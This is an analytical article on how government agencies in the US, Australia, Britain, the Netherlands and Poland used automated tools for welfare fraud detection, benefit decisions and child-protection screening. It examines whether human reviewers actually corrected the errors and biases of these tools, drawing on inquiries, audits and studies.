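Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes came from averaging, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Investigators who used averaging would make the same mistake as the software. If the same proportions held for all the cases with an investigator, averaging would account for about 32 of the 44 percentage points. Ending the practice would have prevented many more of these errors than adding a second investigator to apply it.

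The 15 percent is a better measure of what ordinary casework could add. Staff changed the result in about 1,000 cases, or 7 percent of those they had rechecked by then, because they managed to speak to the claimant. Some of the late information might also have changed the original decision if someone had waited for it.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not meant to cheat. It also reversed averaging cases when the employer would not supply weekly figures, so some reversals mean only that nobody could prove fraud. The 85 percent is therefore the share of *fraud findings* that the agency could not defend, and the share of people who owed nothing must be lower. The difference between fraud and an honest mistake was worth a lot of money to claimants, because the heavy penalties applied only to fraud. By August 2017 the agency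 was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Since August 2015, trained staff have had to review every potential fraud case, but complaints have continued. In 2021 the news site Bridge Michigan reported that the agency was taking nearly $300 every two weeks from the benefits of a woman it had cleared of fraud, to collect a disputed debt. Her lawyer said he heard from people with similar problems every day. His account can't show how common such cases are, but requiring staff to review fraud cases doesn't help someone whose problem is debt collection.

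### Robodebt: averaging on a national scale

Australia made much the same mistake with wages, but it lasted longer and affected many more people. Between 2015 and 2019, its Department of Human Services ran the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the year. Information Age explains that the department divided the yearly figure by 26 and raised a debt if the result was higher than the income a person had reported.

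Suppose a man works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and then loses his job. He claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half and correctly reports that he earns nothing. Under this example's invented rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight on the benefit | Using his actual income | Using his averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
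| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, he appears to owe A$5,850 when he actually owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if he had earned the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady jobs all year seldom need unemployment benefits. An expert who prepared a report for the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

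The department had matched data with the tax office long before Robodebt. Each year it picked out the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, and a compliance officer checked each one. The officer asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, could require the employer to provide detailed pay records. According to an Australian Senate committee, this burden then moved to recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers they had long since left.

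If they couldn't, the department relied on the average. According to the passages of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the department took repayments out of current benefits, and when former recipients did not respond, it sent debt collectors after them and could seize their tax refunds.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the legal journal LSJ. Staff had limited the bad rule's effects by asking people about their pay first. Removing that step also let the department use the rule far more often. Information Age reports that the department began making as many interventions in a week as it had previously made in a year. If each had taken an officer half an hour, 20,000 a week would have required more than 260 full-time staff. A department that had to pay for those checks would have had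 a strong reason to pursue only the most suspicious cases.

Having staff involved was not enough by itself, however. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a manual programme among the scheme's early versions. The total of unlawful debts starts from July 2015, so it probably includes some that officers raised manually.

The debts totalled A$1.73 billion, claimed from more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported when the inquiry ended. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

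A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. It consisted largely of refunds and cancelled debts, and included A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the inquiry later allowed the victims to reopen the settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the latest payments are due before the end of 2026 and the government has promised to exempt them from tax.

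The inquiry, a royal commission, concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This is fair if the human element means an officer who phones the employer, but an officer who only compared the same two figures and approved the debt would have changed nothing. The list of recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) includes more face-to-face support and more social workers, and separately a clear way to seek review of automated decisions. The commission also asked agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Of these measures, publication would have been the most likely to expose averaging early, since anyone who knew how casual workers are paid could have spotted the flaw.

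### Jobseekers who lost their payments

Australia's next failure was much smaller, and this time staff did speak to the people affected. Jobseekers on income support must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private companies, called providers, set most of the tasks and record when jobseekers don't complete them. After repeated failures a jobseeker enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure can lead to cancellation of their payment, which means losing four weeks' money and having to apply again.

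Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia talks to the jobseeker and decides whether there was a reasonable excuse. If the officer records that there was none, the software cancels the payment. This was lawful until April 2022, because the law required the government to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed the wording from *must* to *may*, so officers had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even without a reasonable excuse, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

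Nobody changed the software or the officers' instructions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the employment department's policy team had assumed its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy team understood the new law. The Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that the cancellations were unlawful from April 2022 until the department paused them in July 2024. The 985 cancellations affected 964 people.

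An officer had considered each case, so these were not solely automated decisions in the ordinary sense. But the officer had answered only one of the two questions required by law, and the software went ahead without an answer to the other. Checking whether a person took part would not have revealed the problem, and the agencies' own quality assurance missed it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 percent of the people affected were First Nations Australians, who made up 16 percent of the employment service's users. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading. The figures don't explain the disparity, which may have begun well before the software was involved, with the tasks that providers set or the failures they recorded.

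The results of officers' conversations with jobseekers provide some support for that. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the penalty zone. After speaking to the jobseeker, officers rejected 27 percent of these failures, or about 4,900. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the jobseeker had to do, such as turning up at the wrong time or place.

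Officers also assess whether people can meet the requirements before they enter the penalty zone. In three months of 2024 they carried out 3,820 of these assessments and found that 51 percent of the jobseekers could not. In 60 percent of those cases, or nearly a third of all the assessments, the main reason was something the jobseeker had not disclosed before. It came out in conversation, and rereading the file would not have revealed it.

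Some officers may have been too lenient, so the overturned decisions were not all necessarily wrong. People also made most of the mistakes the officers corrected, since the providers' staff decide whether an excuse is valid. The figures are evidence for having someone else listen to the claimant, whether a person or a computer made the first decision.

But the conversation often came late. In the penalty zone, a new failure automatically stops a jobseeker's payment before they can explain. The Ombudsman recommended giving people five days to respond first, which would keep payments going while someone checks.

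By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,964 to 604 of the 964 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman found the process unfair, partly because people who wanted more had to track down old records to prove their losses. Under Robodebt, people trying to show that they owed nothing also had to track down old records.

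## Whether staff correct fraud flags: Britain, the Netherlands and Poland

The Australian officers who overturned so many recorded failures had spoken to the jobseeker first. Staff who check a fraud model's output often have only a file, yet agencies point to these staff when asked how they protect innocent claimants. Britain, the Netherlands and Poland all had officials review the software's output before a decision was made, and each country offers some evidence of how much those officials changed.

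### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage may ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

The department once made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. After applications moved online, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department then added several controls, including a machine-learning model, in use since 2021, that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent.

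DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes how the department handles requests for advances. If no control picks out a request, the department usually pays the same day. If the model rates it as high-risk, a member of staff looks at the available information and approves or refuses it. The reviewer does not see a risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case. The department also sends reviewers randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low-risk.

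This is a good design because it avoids automation bias, since reviewers can't defer to a machine's assessment they never see. The harm to honest claimants also seems modest, as the median delay for flagged requests that staff approved was one day. However, the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and it excludes people whom staff wrongly refused. Those people can appeal or ask again, and their main benefit claim continues separately.

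The department published two ratios comparing each group of claimants with a reference group. The first compares how often the model flagged claimants, and the second compares how often a flag ended in refusal. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
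| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Foreign nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results are most troubling for people aged 55 to 65. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were little more than half as likely to prove correct. The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The department conceded the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but it still found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. These figures predate the retraining. The department sent MPs a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

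A flag was about as likely to be right for foreign nationals as for UK nationals, but the model flagged requests from foreign nationals more often, so it wrongly flagged a larger share of them. Suppose that one flag in five is right for both groups, and that the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals. It would then flag about 23 of every 1,000 from foreign nationals. Of those flags, 8 would be wrong for UK nationals and about 18 for foreign nationals.

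The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into this and closed the matter in August 2026. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), confidential information from the department satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A model can still produce the same gap without using nationality, through other features that are more common among foreigners, such as a short history in British records.

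Nobody can run the same comparison for race or sex, because too few flagged claimants answered the department's equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence that Trendall quotes, that the department may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities by disability, among other things. In the newer figures, the model was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness than to flag others, but the department warns that reported illness is not a measure of disability.

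### How many flags were right

The department says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. The fairness assessment doesn't give the share of flags that proved correct, and that share can't be calculated from the ratio alone. If 1 percent of randomly sampled requests were fraudulent, about 3 percent of flags would be correct, but if 20 percent were fraudulent, 58 percent of flags would be correct.

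The department estimates fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million, which is at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. If the share of requests is similar, a rough upper limit for correct flags is 2.9 times that share, or about 22 percent. So perhaps one flag in five was right at most, and possibly far fewer. The true limit could be higher, because the £60 million leaves out fraud that the controls stopped. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Schofield, the department's most senior official, acknowledges that no formal programme of random checks measures how many requests are fraudulent.

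*Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2026) repeats a much-quoted figure of more than 200,000 people wrongly flagged, but that figure is for a different tool. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that the department had used that other tool to choose housing benefit claims for review, and that about a third of the flagged claims had turned out to be wrong. That is a respectable result for choosing which claims to check, though most of the people selected had done nothing wrong.

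Even a published share of correct flags would need careful interpretation, because the department counts a flag as correct when staff refuse the request. If a reviewer wrongly refuses an honest claimant, that flag still counts as correct. The developers also trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, so it may have picked up the prejudices of earlier staff. Hiding the model's score from reviewers stops them from deferring to it, but they may still share those prejudices.

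The financial return has been small. Schofield puts the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that the model flagged and staff rejected, or at most about £700 a rejection. He argues that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraud, which is plausible but gives MPs little information about this control. When Trendall's publication asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, the department did not say. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* gives a figure of about £70 million over three years, but that figure covers all the department's advanced analytics.

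Whether the reviews were worth the staff time depends on the missing number, the share of flags that were right. If one flag in five was right, staff reviewed 35,000 requests to reject 7,000, and each review saved up to £143, well above the cost of half an hour's work. If one in twenty was right, they reviewed 140,000 requests and each review saved no more than £36. In that case, little would be left after paying for the staff and the software, and 133,000 honest people would have waited longer for money they needed quickly.

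### Choosing whom to review

The sums are much larger in Targeted Case Review, the department's programme for checking existing Universal Credit claims. A review may find that someone is receiving too much, too little or the right amount, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. By March 2025 about 6,000 staff were working on the programme. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. That is roughly £500 a claim. Big Issue reports that the department now expects savings of £13.6 billion by March 2030.

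The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the advances model was the only machine-learning model the department had deployed, with four others in development and testing. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported a live test of a model that helps choose claims for these reviews. The department has a strong financial motive, because if better selection increased the expected savings by only 1 percent, the gain would be £136 million, many times what the advances model has saved. Better selection could also spare people with correct claims an unnecessary review.

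The department responds to worries about bias by saying that staff will make every decision. It had given Parliament a similar answer a month earlier. In the written question and answer *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the government, replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, but gave none of the figures. Her answer is compatible with the advances model only if a staff check for fraud doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

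Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* gives the department's position some support, even though Foxglove campaigns against harmful uses of technology. The group found that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases without the scores, and concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. Qian also notes that Britain's data protection regulator found no evidence that the department's algorithms caused undue harm or financial loss.

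But an algorithm that doesn't affect a review's result can still determine who is reviewed. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit 'case reviews'* (2026) describes a claimant whom the department reviewed repeatedly even though it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. A fair official at the end of each review would not have spared her the next one, although her complaint is about the reviews themselves and so is not evidence against the new model.

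Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* says the advances model profiled about a million people in a year and calls it "riddled with algorithmic bias". That description is stronger than the published results justify, since some of the disparities match differences in how often staff found fraud. Critics also object to the model's secrecy, with better reason. DWP withholds 17 entries from the model's official transparency record on the grounds that publishing them could help criminals. This is a fair reason to hide which details raise a score, but DWP also withholds the number of people the model flags, and it is hard to see how knowing that would help a fraudster.

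The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) agreed to release its analyses of bias after MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found that it "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

### What Dutch officials could not see

British reviewers see neither the risk score nor the reasons behind it. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims knew that the software had rated a family as high-risk but not why, which was much worse than the British arrangement.

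The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that this official received no information about what had produced the score. Not having Dutch nationality, among other factors, raised it. Alves Tomé's *The Implications of Automated Decision-Making Systems in Welfare Fraud Detection* notes that officials had used nationality to judge the risk of fraud before the software arrived.

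An official who isn't told why the software flagged a file can't check whether the reason is sound. She could phone the nursery if she knew the reason was an impossible number of childcare hours, or object if she knew it was the mother's nationality. Without a reason, she can only search the whole file for whatever triggered the flag, already believing that something is wrong.

For years the tax administration read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, so almost any shortfall it found was ruinous. For example, a mother who received €10,000 and should have paid €800 herself, but had receipts for only €600, had to repay the full €10,000 because of the €200 shortfall. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

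The review failed for two reasons. Officials could not see why a family had been selected, and a rule turned any trivial fault they found into a crippling debt. Giving officials the reasons for the selection would have helped only with the first problem, and perhaps not always, because they had treated nationality as a warning sign before any software did. More careful checking would have made the second problem worse by finding more missing receipts.

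The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. That December the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications its staff should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in 2025, with unusual access to the city's work.

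The city did most of what critics of such systems ask for. Its developers used 15 characteristics of an application and left out nationality and gender. They chose a type of model that let staff see how much each characteristic contributed to a score. They consulted outside experts and a council that included benefit recipients, who opposed the project throughout. Tests on past investigations showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers reweighted the cases in the training data until the gap shrank.

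In 2023 the city ran a pilot of about three months on real applications. The model was again biased, but in a different way: it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city, which had wanted fewer and better-targeted investigations, dropped the model.

A correction that worked on old files failed on new applicants, which is a reason to treat any fairness result as provisional until a live test confirms it. Amsterdam also set its model a harder test than the British department did, comparing it with the caseworkers who already made the selection. The British figure of 2.9 comes from comparing the model with picking requests at random. Caseworkers can also do better than chance, for example by spotting an altered payslip, so the British result doesn't show that the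 model improves on staff.

Smart Check strongly supports Green's argument that governments should prove a tool works before relying on human oversight of it. The city abandoned the tool before it became routine, so no one had to depend on a reviewer to correct its mistakes.

### Polish clerks and the computer's profile

Poland provides one of the few published figures on how often welfare staff depart from a computer's output, although its system did not look for fraud. From 2014, clerks in employment offices interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into software, which assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the office could offer. People with the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, could get much less help than those with the second.

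Clerks could change the profile. Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases. He said this was because they had too little time to think about the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the computer was objective.

Unlike the Dutch officials, these clerks had just talked to the person, so they could have noticed that an answer was misleading or that the computer's questions didn't cover the real obstacle. But the conversation did little good if it was mainly for filling in the computer's form. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government ended it the following year.

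### Why reviewers go along

*How context matters* (2025), an article in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, observes that much of the earlier research on oversight dealt with the limits of human thinking. It examines whether frontline welfare staff are able to oversee automated decisions, with attention to the context they work in. The Polish reasons suggest that context is the right focus. Only the belief that computers are objective is psychological. The shortage of time and the fear of supervisors come from how the office is run, and a course on automation bias would not change either.

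Time matters most when disagreeing with the computer takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a clerk sees 20 people a day and can accept the computer's profile of each person with one click, but needs 15 minutes to justify changing it. If she changes four profiles she thinks are wrong, she spends an hour justifying the changes, and the people in the waiting room wait longer. If she also has a target for the number of cases closed, losing that hour makes it harder to meet.

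*Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) measured part of this effect in an experiment where 2,784 people checked labels that software had suggested. The experiment varied, among other things, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged. Those who had to make corrections put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Correcting a label was far less work than writing a justification for a supervisor, and nobody would blame the participants for the result.

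Experiments also help distinguish deference to machines from deference to advice in general. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three studies they ran in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, then decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew.

| Study | Participants | Deferred more to the algorithm than to an expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
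|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 people | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 people | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, participants were more willing to accept a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from a machine or a person. If this happens in benefits offices, reviewers will correct some of a model's errors but leave uncorrected those that harm groups people already distrust. The civil servants in the third study did not show this bias. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually alert to it, so we can't assume that officials elsewhere are as careful.

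Biased advice had a much larger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson and colleagues, in which 528 people chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. With no advice, or with neutral advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90 percent of the time, so human review did little to correct the bias.

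The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, and they do not seem to. Wilson and colleagues asked whether people follow bad advice from a machine at all, and they often do. The second question matters more to a claimant. But none of the participants could phone the person they were judging, and few had experience of the job in the experiment, so the figures can't be applied to a benefits office.

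Britain hides the score from reviewers, so they can't simply follow it. But a reviewer who doesn't know what looked suspicious may concentrate on the wrong part of the file, as the Dutch officials must often have done. One compromise is to let her reach a view first and then show her the specific discrepancy, so that she can check it without starting from a presumption of guilt.

### What an override rate can show

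The Polish figure of 0.58 percent doesn't by itself prove that clerks rubber-stamped the computer's choice. The invented offices below each handle 1,000 outputs and change six of them.

| | Wrong outputs at the start | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 6 | 0 | 194 |
| Office C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

All three have an override rate of 0.6 percent. Staff in Office A are perfect, those in Office B miss nearly every error, and Office C would get better results without review. In general, *r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *r* is the override rate, *e* the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that staff correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. An agency that publishes only *r* leaves *e*, *c* and *f* unknown. A high override rate is no more reassuring,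 since it may come from a large *f*.

For Polish profiling, *e* would have been hard to establish even with full access to the records. The third profile cut the help that could have led to a job, so a person who was placed in it and stayed unemployed would not show that the computer was right. The override rate of 0.58 percent also misses cases where a clerk guessed which profile an answer would produce and worded it accordingly. The reasons that Niklas reports are better evidence of weak review than this rate, because a clerk who accepts a profile out of fear of her supervisor has not reviewed it, even if the profile is right.

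Britain allows a more informative test because it mixed flagged requests with random ones and did not tell staff which were which. Staff refused the flagged requests 2.9 times as often, so they must have been responding to something in the files. If they had refused every request, or a fixed share out of habit, they would have refused both groups equally often. This result doesn't show whether they were responding to evidence of fraud or to a shared suspicion of certain claimants. The department would have to give a sample of the refused requests to a second group of staff and have them speak to the claimants to find out.

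## Whether staff improve on risk scores: child protection and housing

Officials who check fraud flags often have only the records the software has already used. Call screeners in child protection also have what a caller has just told them about a child. Some American counties give these screeners a risk score as well, and researchers have studied in detail how they use it. This research is the best evidence that staff can improve on a triage tool, although much of it compares staff with a fully automated system that nobody has run.

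### How Allegheny County scores a call

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so staff do not use the tool for those decisions. They can choose whether to investigate the other reports, about four in five, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

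According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener who receives a report of this kind takes the details, checks everyone in the household against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. Its developers used nearly 77,000 earlier reports, with 800 items of information, to find which factors were associated with serious trouble later. The current version estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The score therefore forecasts what the authorities will do, which is an imperfect measure of danger because harm can go undiscovered and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

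At the top and bottom of the scale, the screener sees a recommendation and no number.

| Score | Children in the home | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| All other cases | | The score | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, but it takes more effort to disagree with the software when doing so would spare a family an investigation. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a supervisor must explicitly approve a decision not to investigate a high-risk family, while investigating a low-risk family needs no such approval.

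Staff still disagree with the tool often. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they rejected 39 percent of its automatic recommendations to investigate, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). That is a far higher share than the Polish clerks rejected, but it doesn't show that staff rejected the right ones.

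### Why poor families have fuller records

The tool draws on records of child welfare cases, public welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services, so it has the same gap as the systems in Lévesque's example of the two families. Treatment at a county clinic adds a record to the warehouse, but private therapy does not. If families who used the county's mental health services were more likely to have children removed in the past, the poorer family will get a higher score for the same illness.

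Critics told the Associated Press (2023) that relying on data collected largely from poor people could automate discrimination by income, race or disability. In an audit, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) also objected that families had no way to amend old data. They wrote that some of the predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families (quoted in HRDAG, 2023).

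The county can fairly argue that some of these records help predict danger, and that ignoring them could leave children at risk. But because such records are missing for better-off families, a child in danger in one of those families may also get a score that is too low. Leaving out the public records would treat the two families alike, but it wouldn't help anyone find that child.

The dispute has reached the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, filed a complaint there on behalf of the Hackney family, alleging disability discrimination, and filed or helped with similar claims for two other families. The department considered a formal investigation. These are allegations, not findings that the county broke the law. Allegheny County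 Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California dropped its plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

### What staff did when the scores were wrong

A software fault let researchers test whether screeners notice bad scores. After the launch in Allegheny, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, all cases where staff had a choice.

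Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with scores between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, but only about 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who never saw the score, then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited in this range, but for only 15 percent of the rest. So the screeners were finding families that a second official also thought needed help, not simply reproducing the correct score.

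Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66 percent of all cases the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. Below the top of the scale, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. Green acknowledges this study as evidence in favour of human review, but it is limited evidence that review would protect someone falsely flagged for fraud, because staff were better at catching missed dangers than false alarms.

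The study has some limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and some families marked by mistake may have needed a visit anyway. Screeners could also look up the true history in the data system. Private therapy produces the same kind of misleading zero but leaves no record for them to find.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether staff were more likely to spare families from richer neighbourhoods, and found no sign of it among the highest-scoring cases. This is reassuring about favouritism, but it also gives no sign that staff were correcting for poor families' fuller records, which would have led them to overrule more of the high scores in poor neighbourhoods.

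### Racial gaps with and without staff

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected figures are below.

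| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5 percent | 42.7 percent | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2 percent | 43.1 percent | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9 percent | 50.0 percent | 17.9 points |

Staff who had the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Researchers learned some of their reasons by watching them work. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that one worker ignored an old criminal record because a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

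But the simulation exaggerates the contrast. It assumes that the county would investigate every child in the high-risk category, or 59 percent of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47 percent. If the county had investigated only the children marked for mandatory investigation, it would have investigated 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. A cut-off that produced as many investigations as staff carried out would probably give a gap between 11.7 and 17.9 points, which is still wider than the gap in the staff's decisions.

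Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the county introduced it, and find that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 19 percent overall and by 46 percent among families with the same score. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, which they disclose. Their result looks more favourable than the small change in the table, but they covered a longer period and adjusted for risk. The two papers could also both be right, because Rittenhouse and colleagues ask whether the score improved on staff working alone, while Cheng and colleagues ask whether staff improved on the score.

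It is less clear whether staff were more accurate. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children, and staff with the tool were right for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, staff were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 percent compared with 48.4 percent for the score alone. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also point out that screeners are not trying to predict removals, so a test based on removals does not measure how well they do their job.

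Before-and-after comparisons are also weak because other things changed at the same time. A Stanford evaluation found that after the tool arrived, the share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case fell by 20 percent. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the share also fell by 18.4 percent among the abuse reports, where the tool had no influence, so almost all of the 20 percent fall must have had another cause.

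### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial that shows staff the scores of only some families, chosen at random, avoids this problem. Grimon and Mills ran one in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children, and reported it in *Better Together?* (2025). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read out each report and looked up the family's history. For families in the treatment group, they could then see a score from 1 to 20 before continuing the discussion. The score summarised past records and took no account of the new allegation. Using it was voluntary, and teams noted it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

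The team linked the children to hospital records across the state. Without the score, there were about 166 later hospital admissions with an injury per 1,000 children, compared with about 34 fewer, or 21 percent less, when staff had the score. This estimate is uncertain, because a difference at least that large would appear by chance about seven times in a hundred if the score had no effect. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, with slightly stronger statistical evidence.

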